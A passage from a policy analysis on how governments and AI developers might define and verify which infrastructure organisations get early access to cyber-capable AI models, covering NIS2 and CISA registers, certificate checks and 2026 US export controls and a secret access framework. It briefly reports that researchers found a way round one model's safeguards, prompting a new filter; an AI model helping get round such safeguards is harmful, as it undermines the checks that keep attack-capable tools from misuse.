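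This test is closer to an AI developer's concern than the 2007 one, because it covers only damage that a cyber incident could cause. A dam that might collapse in an earthquake could belong on the classified asset list, but if it had no networked controls, it would not belong on the section 9 list, and its owner would have little use for a model that finds software flaws.

#### Systemically important entities

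NSM-22 requires CISA to list organisations instead of assets. These "systemically important entities" own, operate or otherwise control infrastructure whose disruption could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. Harm cascades when one failure causes others, as when a power cut stops water pumps and the loss of water closes hospitals. Sector agencies can nominate organisations, but the memorandum does not prescribe a method for choosing among them.

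The new list also satisfies the requirement in section 9, so the government no longer needs to keep two lists. But the tests are not identical. A cyberattack that devastated one region without affecting the rest of the country could meet the section 9 test but might not be nationally significant.

Federal agencies use the list to decide who should get risk information and other help first, and regulators can consider it when they set security requirements. Of all the American categories, this is the closest to what an early-access scheme needs, because its purpose is to direct scarce help to particular organisations. However, the list is secret, which is a drawback for developers. Being on it is also not the same as being selected as a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on early access to powerful AI models.

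### Covered entities under the incident-reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers many more organisations. It requires "covered entities" to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress limited the duty to organisations in the sixteen sectors and left CISA to decide which of those organisations to include.

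CISA published its proposed test in April 2024. An organisation in one of the sectors would be covered if it was large enough or met a criterion specific to its sector.

CISA's proposed size test would cover companies too large to count as small under the federal Small Business Administration's limits. These limits vary by industry, with some set between 100 and 1,500 employees and others between $2.25 million and $47 million in annual revenue. CISA reasoned that attackers are more likely to target larger organisations and that successful attacks on them do more harm. Size alone would require some companies that few people would call vital, such as a national restaurant chain, to report incidents.

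The sector criteria would bring in smaller organisations because of what they do. They include:

- hospitals with at least 100 beds, and "critical access hospitals", which are small and mostly rural
- makers of certain drugs and medical devices
- water suppliers that serve more than 3,300 people
- suppliers of information technology to the federal government
- vendors of hardware or software for operational technology, meaning systems that control physical equipment such as pumps
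- organisations that carry out functions related to domain names

CISA proposed no special criteria for food and agriculture, so only size would count there.

Some of these criteria measure importance more directly than NIS2 does. One would automatically cover the fifteen-person waterworks, which NIS2 leaves to officials' discretion, if it supplied more than 3,300 people.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the proposal can cover an organisation whose own systems don't meet the PATRIOT Act's definition of critical infrastructure, because it is meant to reduce risk across whole sectors. Organisations would also have to work out for themselves which sector they belonged to. If an organisation applying for an AI tool called itself a covered entity, it would therefore be giving the developer its own opinion rather than the result of an official check.

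CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover 316,244 entities, and ComplianceHub (2026), a website about regulation, still puts the number at more than 300,000. That is about twice the rough estimate for NIS2, and more than 1,500 times the number of organisations in Project Glasswing in June.

Many companies thought the proposal covered too many of them. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the number and range of companies covered among the main objections. CISA planned online meetings for March and April 2026 to hear more suggestions, but a lapse in Homeland Security's funding disrupted them, and CISA held a series in June.

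The agency sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) by the email-security company Paubox, which described the scope as still open. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 10 November. The size limits, the sector criteria and the estimated total could all change before publication. No organisation has to report under CIRCIA yet, so a developer that required covered-entity status for access would be relying on a draft.

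### How the definition changes the size of the group

The figures below count different things, and one company may own many assets, but that does not fully explain such large differences.

| Category | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen sectors | Organisations | Millions |
| CIRCIA covered entities, as proposed in 2024 | Organisations | 316,244 |
| National Asset Database, 2006 | Assets | 77,069 |
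| Classified priority list, 2021 | Assets | 1,404 |
| Top level of that list, 2021 | Assets | 88 |
| Section 9 list and systemically important entities | Infrastructure and organisations | Not public |

Farms alone outnumber the assets in the top level of the 2021 list by more than 20,000 to one. A politician or an AI company could promise early access for "critical infrastructure" and mean either group. A developer with 88 recipients could interview every security team and send engineers to help. If it had 316,244, it would have to automate nearly all its checks, and some intruders and dishonest applicants would probably get through. Promising access to millions would amount to a public release, even if they had to apply.

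The shorter lists are also likely to favour large operators, because officials who look for catastrophic consequences will tend to choose them. Many of these operators already have security teams and can buy help. The smaller organisations that most need help would have to get early access to the tools another way.

### The five organisations in the United States

The table below shows how the five invented organisations would be treated if they were all American. The third column is a judgement about how the section 9 and systemic tests would apply, since officials decide each case.

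| Organisation | Sector | "Greatest risk" or systemically important | Covered by CIRCIA as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 300 staff | Healthcare and public health | Unlikely | Depends on its hospitals and revenue |
| Food producer, 60 staff | Food and agriculture | Very unlikely | No |
| DNS provider, 12 staff | Information technology | Unlikely | Yes |
| Water-software vendor, 20 staff | Information technology | Unlikely | Yes |
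| Cryptography library | Information technology, loosely | Unlikely | No, unless it forms a legal body |

The hospital group is essential under NIS2, but its status in the United States would depend on factors largely unrelated to its computers. With 300 staff, it probably has no hospital with 100 beds, but it would still be covered if one of its sites was a critical access hospital or if its annual revenue exceeded $47 million. Of two groups with the same staff, software and weaknesses, one could therefore be covered and the other not because only one was in a remote county.

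The food producer is an important entity in the EU but would be outside CIRCIA, because it has 60 employees and the American size limits for food manufacturers are in the hundreds or higher. It would be in the US food and agriculture sector, which also includes every café it supplies.

CISA's proposal would cover the DNS provider because of the service it offers, as NIS2 currently does. Being covered by either rule would not make the firm systemically important. For that, it would probably have to serve websites whose failure would disrupt the whole country, so having thousands of ordinary customers would not be enough.

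NIS2 and CISA's proposal differ most strikingly on the vendor of water-plant software. NIS2 leaves it out, whereas CISA's proposal lists vendors of operational technology and would cover this one at any size. The vendor would be less likely to count as systemically important, because it sells software to water plants rather than owning or operating them. Officials could argue that it "otherwise controls" the plants if its staff could run the pumps remotely, but an ordinary software licence does not give it that power.

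The cryptography library shows the difference between classifying assets and classifying organisations. Its code might meet the PATRIOT Act's definition if enough vital systems would fail without it. But CISA's proposal applies to entities with legal standing, which the project lacks. If the volunteers set up a foundation, the proposal could well cover it, because one of the information technology criteria includes organisations that maintain software performing "a function critical to trust", which suits cryptography. A foundation would not bring the project into a recognised category under NIS2. If CISA's proposal did cover the foundation, the volunteers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident but would still have no right to use any AI tool.

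## Turning a legal category into a list that can be checked

Organisations that work out their own status under NIS2 receive no licence to show a supplier. An AI developer that reserved early access for essential entities would therefore need its own way to check applicants.

Suppose that the 300-person hospital group is German and applies as an essential entity. Its application has six steps:

1. The group claims to be essential.
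2. It offers proof.
3. The developer matches the proof to a legal entity.
4. The group names the staff who will use the model.
5. The two sides agree which systems those staff may test.
6. The developer renews the access, or withdraws it when something changes.

Applicants can honestly get the first step wrong. A group that counts part-time staff as full-time might call itself essential when it is only important under NIS2. In a survey in late 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) found that almost half of German companies had never heard the term NIS2, according to heise online's *21st BSI Security Congress*. A criminal who wanted the model would probably pose as a real hospital, whose status is easy to guess, so the developer has to check the applicant's identity as well as its status.

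### What the NIS2 registers contain

The obvious proof that an organisation falls in the legal category would be an entry in an official register. NIS2 requires each member state to keep a national list under Article 3, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to keep a registry under Article 27.

| | National list (Article 3) | ENISA registry (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on it | All essential and important entities, and firms that register domain names | DNS, cloud, data-centre and managed security providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses |
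| Who compiles it | National authorities, from what organisations submit | ENISA, from what national contact points forward |
| Minimum contents | Name, address, contact details, sector, member states served, IP ranges | Similar details, but no IP ranges |
| Time allowed to report a change | Two weeks | Three months |

IP ranges are the blocks of numerical addresses that an organisation's machines use on the internet. The hospital group would appear only on the German list, while the DNS provider would appear on a national list and in ENISA's registry.

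An early draft of NIS2 would have had companies report directly to ENISA for a register. Negotiators questioned the register's purpose and suggested that companies report to their national authorities first, according to a Council of the EU document. Under the final directive, companies report to those authorities first.

Neither register has to record how well an organisation protects itself. Finland's form comes slightly closer to doing so than most, because Traficom's *Finnish Transport and Communications Agency’s list of NIS2 entities* (2025) includes whether an organisation belongs to a voluntary scheme for sharing security information.

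### How far the registers rely on self-registration

NIS2 allows member states to have organisations register themselves. Traficom gets its data mainly from an online form, and its list covers only the sectors it supervises, which do not include healthcare. Germany has a single portal at the BSI. An organisation opens a general company account before registering there, as DENIC's *BSI registration under NIS 2* explains.

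About 11,500 organisations had registered by the German deadline of 6 March 2026, more than 4,000 of them in the final week, according to heise online's *BSI*. The BSI then gave latecomers until the end of July. *Ein Jahr NIS-2* (Löw, 2026) reports a total of 20,141 by the end of September, against about 29,500 expected. The BSI has taken the first steps towards fining organisations that failed to register.

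The German government does not accept that thousands are missing. *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Born, 2026) explains that the expected total was a Federal Statistical Office estimate based on data from 2019 to 2022. So nobody knows whether some 9,000 organisations have ignored the law or whether the law never covered that many. Austria is further behind, with a registration period that runs until 4 January 2027 (Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, WKÖ, 2026), so an Austrian hospital could be essential today and not yet be on any list.

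A developer therefore cannot treat a missing entry as proof that an applicant is not covered by the law. An entry is only modest evidence that the applicant is covered, since it may rest on the applicant's own answers, and it is no evidence that the applicant is trustworthy. A covered company has to register whether or not the authorities trust it. The Russian security company Kaspersky registered with the BSI as a "very important entity", the German equivalent of an essential entity, according to Telecompaper's *Kaspersky Labs registers with German BSI for NIS2 compliance*. The BSI had warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus software in March 2022.

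The hospital group would have better proof if the state had identified it as a critical entity, because it could show the developer the official letter. But Germany planned to have critical entities register themselves as well, and in July 2026 it deleted the registration deadline without setting a new one. Born's article also quotes the security specialist Manuel Atug, who expected the regulation defining the thresholds no earlier than the autumn.

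### Whether an AI developer could consult the registers

NIS2 gives private companies no right to search either register. ENISA opens its registry to national authorities on request. Authorities may exchange confidential information only where they need it to apply the directive, under Article 2(13) in Osborne Clarke's copy. The directive does not expressly forbid a member state to publish its list or confirm one company's status, so whether it may do so depends on national law.

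Section 42 of Germany's federal law, reproduced in lexmea's *BSI-Gesetz* (2025), bars access to information and files on matters that include registration, except that parties to a proceeding may inspect their own files. In Finland, Traficom names only public authorities as recipients of its list and does not send the personal data in it outside the European Economic Area.

Organisations can still disclose their own status, as Kaspersky did. The hospital group could forward whatever confirmation it received from the portal, but such a document is easy to forge, and the developer could not compare it with the original.

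A developer might not need the register for ordinary cases. The directive's rules are mechanical enough that *A NIS2 pan-European registry for identifying and classifying essential and important entities* (Steen and Shabani, 2025) turns them into technical requirements for registry software. A developer could look up the hospital group's activity, staff and accounts in public company records and apply the size test itself. This would not work for an organisation that an official had added at their discretion, such as a fifteen-person waterworks.

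### Why a register of critical organisations is sensitive

A stolen register would be dangerous because it puts information in one place, even though much of that information is already public. A thief who copied the German register would have about 20,000 organisations sorted by sector, with addresses to scan for weaknesses and contact details to use in fraudulent emails. Entries that rest on an official's judgement would reveal more. If a small firm is listed as a country's only provider of some service, an attacker learns that nobody could replace it.

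Some organisations may be too sensitive even for a confidential register. The government bill for the German law, Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/1501*, allowed the interior ministry to exempt bodies from registering if they work only in fields such as defence, national security or law enforcement. A developer that relied on the register would miss any exempt bodies.

An eligibility list for a restricted AI model needs even more protection once the organisations on it have access, because a criminal who obtained the list would know which organisations hold logins worth stealing. The criminal could then start with the one that had the weakest security.

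### Published and confidential lists in Japan and Australia

Japan publishes the names of the important infrastructure operators that ministers designate under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The government screens these operators' plans to install key equipment or to outsource its maintenance. The first round, in November 2023, named a little over 200 operators in fourteen sectors. An AI developer anywhere in the world could check an applicant's name against that list in minutes. Publishing the names adds little security risk, because most people in Japan could already have named the big railways, banks and power companies, and the announcements do not include the operators' network addresses.

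Australia designates its most important infrastructure as "systems of national significance" and keeps the names secret. The Department of Home Affairs' *Safeguarding Australia's most critical infrastructure* (2025) announced 13 more, bringing the total to over 220, and named their sectors but not the systems themselves. Australia also keeps a wider register of critical infrastructure assets. The Act that created the register states that it "will not be made public", according to the copy in the Cyber Policy Portal.

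Australian secrecy rules have also limited what operators can disclose. Lawyers Weekly's *National security laws activated to bolster critical infrastructure protection* reported that the government had told companies about their new status, but that the law barred public disclosure of individual declarations. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protected information guidance material* treats even the fact that a system has been declared nationally significant as protected information.

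A 2024 amendment introduced a test based on harm. *Protected information*, a factsheet from the government's infrastructure security centre (CISC), explains that information is protected if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to prejudice national security, defence, or social or economic stability. An Australian power company that wanted to prove its status to an American AI developer would have to decide whether disclosing that status met the test, and a cautious company would ask the government first.

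A published list is easier to check and to challenge, since a company left off it can see which competitors are on it. With a confidential list, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose fairly, and an impostor can claim to be on it because the developer cannot check. Secrecy protects small, obscure organisations far more than famous ones, so a government could reasonably publish the names of large operators and confirm the rest privately.

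Neither country's list would have helped the hospital group much, because neither Japan's first fourteen sectors nor those in the Australian announcement included healthcare.

### Three ways to check an applicant's status

Where the list is confidential, a government could let developers check applicants in one of three ways.

| Method | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds a copy of the list | Searching is cheap, but every developer must secure its copy and keep it current | The developer sees every organisation, including those that never applied |
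| A government body answers yes or no | The government must build and staff a service | The developer learns one applicant's status, and the government learns who is applying for which AI tool |
| The organisation presents a signed certificate | An authority must issue and cancel certificates, but each check costs almost nothing | The developer sees only what is on the certificate, and the government need not know where the organisation used it |

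Giving developers the whole list is the worst of these options. If the rough estimate of 160,000 NIS2 entities is right, each developer would hold data on all of them to check perhaps a few hundred applicants, and a breach at any one developer would expose the data on every entity.

A yes-or-no service reveals much less, although a developer could rebuild the list by asking about one company after another. The government could prevent this by answering only when the developer supplied a one-time code from the applicant. An official could handle a few hundred applications by email, so this method would be the quickest to start. Germany would probably have to change section 42 first.

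A signed certificate would work better for large numbers of organisations. The BSI would write a digital statement, for example that the hospital group is an essential entity until 30 June 2027, and sign it with a secret key. The developer would use the matching public key to check that the BSI had signed the statement and that nobody had altered it since. The certificate would also name the hospital group's own public key, so that a thief could not use a copy. The developer would send the group a random number, which only the holder of the group's secret key could sign correctly. The BSI would also have to publish a list of cancelled certificates or issue certificates that expired quickly.

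However, if the BSI signed whatever organisations entered on its portal, the certificate would only make their own claims look official, so someone would have to check each claim first. At an hour per organisation, checking all 20,141 German entries would keep about twelve officials busy for a year. Checking only those that asked for a certificate would take much less time.

### When the defenders work for another company

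Even when a certificate is valid, the developer may have trouble working out whom it covers. Suppose the hospital group consists of a parent company, two companies that each run a hospital, and a service company that employs the computer staff. An outside security firm monitors the network at night. The certificate might name only the two hospital companies, while everyone able to use the model works for the service company or the security firm.

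The minimum details for a national list do not include a company registration number, though states can ask for more details. A developer that matched applicants by name and address could confuse the hospital company with its parent or with an unrelated clinic with a similar name. The developer should ask for the registration number and confirm that the applicant controls the hospital's web domain.

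Access is harder to decide when a designated hospital hires an outside security firm to defend it. The people who defend the hospital cannot use the tool if the developer admits only the hospital itself. But if the developer admits every contractor, a firm with 200 customers could qualify through one hospital and use the model for all of them. A large enough firm might have its own designation, but that would not show which customers had hired it.

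NIS2's rules on sharing threat information are a partial precedent. They allow suppliers and service providers to join the communities where essential and important entities exchange this information. A developer could likewise let the hospital group sponsor its security firm, restrict the firm to the group's systems, and end its access when the contract ends.

NIS2 status does not depend on anyone's nationality, so it does not settle whether an organisation's foreign employees may use the model. The security firm's night shift, for example, might work from another continent. Their access depends on the developer's terms and on export rules. The same question arises for the Annex A list of organisations that the US Commerce Department cleared on 26 June 2026 to use Claude Mythos 5.

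### Authorising named staff

Someone at the hospital group has to decide which people will use the model. Finland already handles a similar task when organisations register with Traficom. The person registering an organisation logs in with credentials from Suomi.fi, a government identity service, to prove who they are. They also need a specific mandate showing that the organisation has authorised them to report its details.

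An AI developer could require the same two things, but would need a separate mandate, because someone authorised to fill in a government form may not be authorised to run a tool that can write attacks. Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve its security measures and take training, so the developer could reasonably ask a director to approve each user.

The director might still approve people without understanding what the tool does. Staff might share a login or keep one after changing jobs. Individual accounts with a second login check would reduce these risks, as would asking every month for confirmation that each user still works there.

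### Limiting which systems they may test

The hospital group should be able to test only its own systems. The IP ranges on the national list are a poor basis for enforcing that limit. The developer normally cannot see them, and the organisation supplied them itself, so they may contain mistakes. A cloud provider may also host several customers behind one address. Inside the hospital, scanners and infusion pumps typically use private addresses that thousands of other networks also use.

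The hospital may also use systems it doesn't own. It may lease a scanner whose manufacturer forbids security testing, or keep patient records on a supplier's servers that also hold other hospitals' records. The developer could ask for a list of systems, and for written permission from any outside owner. It could also ask the group to prove that it controls each internet-connected system by placing a code on it.

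None of this would prevent every misuse. A hospital employee could copy a program onto a laptop, find a flaw in it and use that flaw against another hospital. The developer would see only someone testing software that their own hospital uses. Limits on addresses restrict only where the model itself can connect, so the developer would have to rely on monitoring and its contract to address other misuse.

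### Renewal and removal

The hospital group's status may change after the developer has checked it. The group might sell a clinic and fall below 250 staff, or merge with a larger group. It would have to tell the authorities within two weeks if its registered details changed. Fimea's *Notify a change to the entity’s information*, from the Finnish medicines agency, applies the same duty to organisations that no longer meet the criteria. If an organisation forgets, the authority might not notice until its next review, which can be two years away. For critical entities the gap can be four years, although the state must tell an organisation when it has been removed from the list.

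Nobody has to tell the AI developer about any of these changes, and NIS2 does not provide for a supervisor to warn the developer that the hospital has failed a security audit. The developer might find out only if the authority ordered the hospital to publish its failings, which European Union law allows. The developer could address this in its contract, for example by requiring a copy of every incident warning the hospital sends to the authorities, and by making access expire after a few months unless the group proved its status again.

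Losing a designation should not always end access the same day. If a hospital group were reclassified from essential to important because three people had left, its computers would need just as much protection, and cutting it off could interrupt the repair of a serious flaw. A stolen login or evidence of misuse would justify stopping access at once, but any exploits the staff had already produced would remain on the hospital's computers until somebody deleted them.

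## US government lists of approved users in 2026

In June 2026, the United States government began choosing which organisations could use particular AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a general policy on early access. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to block two new Anthropic models. On 26 June it cleared more than 100 organisations, named in Annex A to a letter, to use one of them. The government has not published the list, and it has kept secret the framework it completed in August for reviewing later models and choosing who gets them early.

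### Two passages on access in Executive Order 14409

The order addresses access in two places. Section 2, on protecting existing computer systems, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. One purpose of the guidance, under section 2(c)(iii) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is to ease access to security tools for government bodies at every level and for infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The tools can include, "where appropriate", covered frontier models, meaning AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

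The three examples are the kind of small operator that the strictest American lists tend to miss, but the passage does not entitle them to anything. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, so CISA could not use one to make an AI developer serve a rural hospital. CISA was also new to these models. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had received Anthropic's earlier restricted model only about a week before, and that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for using it.

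Section 3 of the order, which covers new models, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. A developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer could also work with the government to select those partners, who would get the model before the public. The order does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

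Neither passage uses the sixteen sectors or any register to decide who qualifies. The order does not define critical infrastructure, although section 2(a) cites a statute to define "National Security Systems". Section 2(c)(iii) relies on its three examples, and section 3(b)(iii) gives only two purposes for selecting partners: to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

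This gives officials wide discretion. If the five invented organisations were American, the hospital group would easily fit section 2(c)(iii), at least if its hospitals were rural. The food producer resembles none of the examples, but CISA could include it because the examples follow the words "such as". The water-software vendor supplies utilities but does not operate one. Officials could still make the vendor, or even the cryptography library, a trusted partner under section 3(b)(iii), because a partner does not have to run infrastructure. They could just as easily choose a cloud company that already employs hundreds of security engineers.

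An organisation that officials did not select could not rely on the order in court, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable right or benefit. Section 2(d) set up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. The hospital group might gain more from this, because it could install the patches without access to a model.

### The export controls of 12 June

Earlier in the year, before the order, officials opposed Anthropic's plan to extend its Mythos model beyond the first 50 or so organisations, citing security concerns, according to Tangermann in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*.

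On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

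Export controls can apply to people inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it. Tech Policy Press noted that it is debatable whether existing law allows officials to treat access to an AI model the same way.

The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the directive was new in two ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn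 the directive.

Accounts of the government's reasons differ. The directive cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed it to concerns that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

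Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A developer can fix a weak safeguard by changing the model, whereas an unsuitable partner is a vetting problem. The public record does not show how much weight officials gave each explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

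### What the letter of 26 June permitted

Two weeks after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to relax it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations in Annex A, their foreign national employees, or its own foreign national employees. All other restrictions stayed in place.

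The June directive, read literally, restricted only foreign nationals, so an American utility with an entirely American staff should not have needed an exemption. But Anthropic could not sort users by nationality and restored Mythos 5 only to the organisations that the government had cleared, so the directive in effect created a list of approved customers.

Whether foreign staff could use the model depended on their employer. An Indian engineer could use it at a listed American bank but not at an unlisted bank in Mumbai. Any foreign defenders who had used Mythos 5 in the three days before the directive remained cut off unless they worked for a listed organisation or Anthropic.

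The exemption covered employees and did not mention contractors. If the hospital group had been on the list, a Canadian analyst it employed could have used Mythos 5, but one at the outside firm that monitors its network overnight might have needed a licence unless that firm was also on the list.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. A listed organisation could therefore have lost access to the model while repairing a serious flaw. The owners of infrastructure on the government's confidential "greatest risk" list can ask for reconsideration, but Axios' account of the letter mentions no such procedure for Annex A.

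The letter left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged, so the government first released the version with fewer safeguards. Officials may have put more faith in knowing who the users were than in the model's refusal to help with attacks. The order of release is harder to explain if their main fear was that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards.

### Who was on the Annex A list

Anthropic announced that the model was returning to American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". In another statement, quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), the company called them "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". These descriptions differ slightly, because a security company that protects power stations is a cyber defender but does not operate any infrastructure.

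Semafor, which broke the story, reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cited a source who told Reuters that it included many Fortune 500 companies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation was American. None of these descriptions mentions the rural hospitals, community banks or local utilities listed in section 2(c)(iii).

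Anthropic's description could still be accurate, since many of the largest American companies run or defend infrastructure. But it doesn't explain why officials chose these organisations over others. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, roughly twice as many as the government cleared. Four days after the letter, Anthropic was still trying to get access for more of its "domestic and international partners". Some American members of Glasswing must therefore have been missing from Annex A, even though Anthropic had chosen them for the importance of their software or services.

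The best evidence of how officials drew up such lists emerged four months later. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of documents in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Twenty-eight of the documents, all emails to AI developers except for one letter from the Commerce Department, identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access. The government withheld these documents partly because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists held by the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

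The Commerce Department letter is probably the one from 26 June. If so, officials started from a list of Anthropic's customers rather than a list of critical infrastructure. They may then have favoured customers that ran infrastructure, but a hospital group that was not a customer would have had no chance of being selected, however many patients depended on it.

### A similar list for OpenAI, and the end of the controls

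On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the release, and OpenAI had told it who the partners were. Semafor called the partners "government-approved". OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly objected to "the government picking the customers", as Fatimah reported.

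The wider release followed on 9 July, so the partners had the model to themselves for 13 days. That is long enough to scan important programs for flaws, but hardly long enough for a hospital that installs updates once a month to patch its machines.

The controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained an additional filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and had found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws.

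After the legal restriction ended, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations the government had approved. It continued to "coordinate with the government" about the rest of Glasswing, including the foreign members. The government's list therefore still affected who could use the model.

Officials kept clearing partners through the summer. The 28 documents that identify the partners are dated from 25 June to 17 September, which was 11 weeks after the controls ended. Officials may have cleared more partners after that, because the lawsuit began in September and they may not have searched for later documents. Anthropic now takes applications for the successor model, Mythos 5.2, but the public record does not show whether the government also has to approve the applicants.

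### The framework that the White House did not publish

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. A White House official confirmed that the administration had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government's index dates the seven-page document to 31 July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among those present. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies that had agreed to the arrangement had to work partly from memory, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September.

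The public knows the contents only through people who attended these meetings or heard about them. The table draws on Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | What people familiar with the framework reported |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, with no clear definition of either condition |
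| Does it cover open models, which anyone can download? | No |
| Who reviews a model? | Officials from across the administration, not a single agency |
| How must the model be kept during the review? | In a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Unclear |
| Can foreign governments be trusted partners? | Unclear |

The definition of a covered model is vague, even though the order required the NSA's director to set a threshold using classified tests. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government is in effect telling companies they will know when they have built such a model.

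The gap over trusted partners matters more for access. Observers had expected the framework to identify these partners or at least explain how the government would choose them. But when the plaintiff in the lawsuit asked for the documents identifying them, the government pointed to its emails to developers. This suggests that officials approve partners for one model at a time and keep no standing list. If so, a hospital group with no contact at an AI company would have nowhere to apply, and a partner approved for one model could not count on getting access to the next.

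In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) who had seen the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The argument over secrecy

Critics of the decision not to publish the rules come from both left and right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" to regulate such an important technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described the result as licensing in all but name (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, but after the events of 12 June, developers may not feel free to refuse.

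In September, more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that secrecy favours the biggest AI companies, which already know the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). People in the industry also told Semafor that companies that have not seen the framework may decline to join it because they cannot tell what they would be agreeing to.

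In August, the White House official defended the decision, telling Axios that for documents of this kind, being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Other defenders cited national security and the fact that the framework was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). In September, a White House official added only that work with industry on putting the framework into practice was continuing.

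National security is a good reason to withhold some of this information. A published threshold might help a developer build a model that falls just below it, and a published list of partners would help criminals choose targets. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners or the procedure for applying would create neither problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made a similar distinction when he told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works.

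The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complains that the executive branch now decides which customers get these models, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October, the government replied that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, though the official's comment in August had implied that the document was unclassified. It also said it could not separate out any part of the records for release, including any selection criteria they contain.

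Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since. Under section 2(c)(iii), the government wants to help American hospitals and water utilities get these tools, but for now they cannot look up the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

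## The planned European access guidance and AI developers' own criteria

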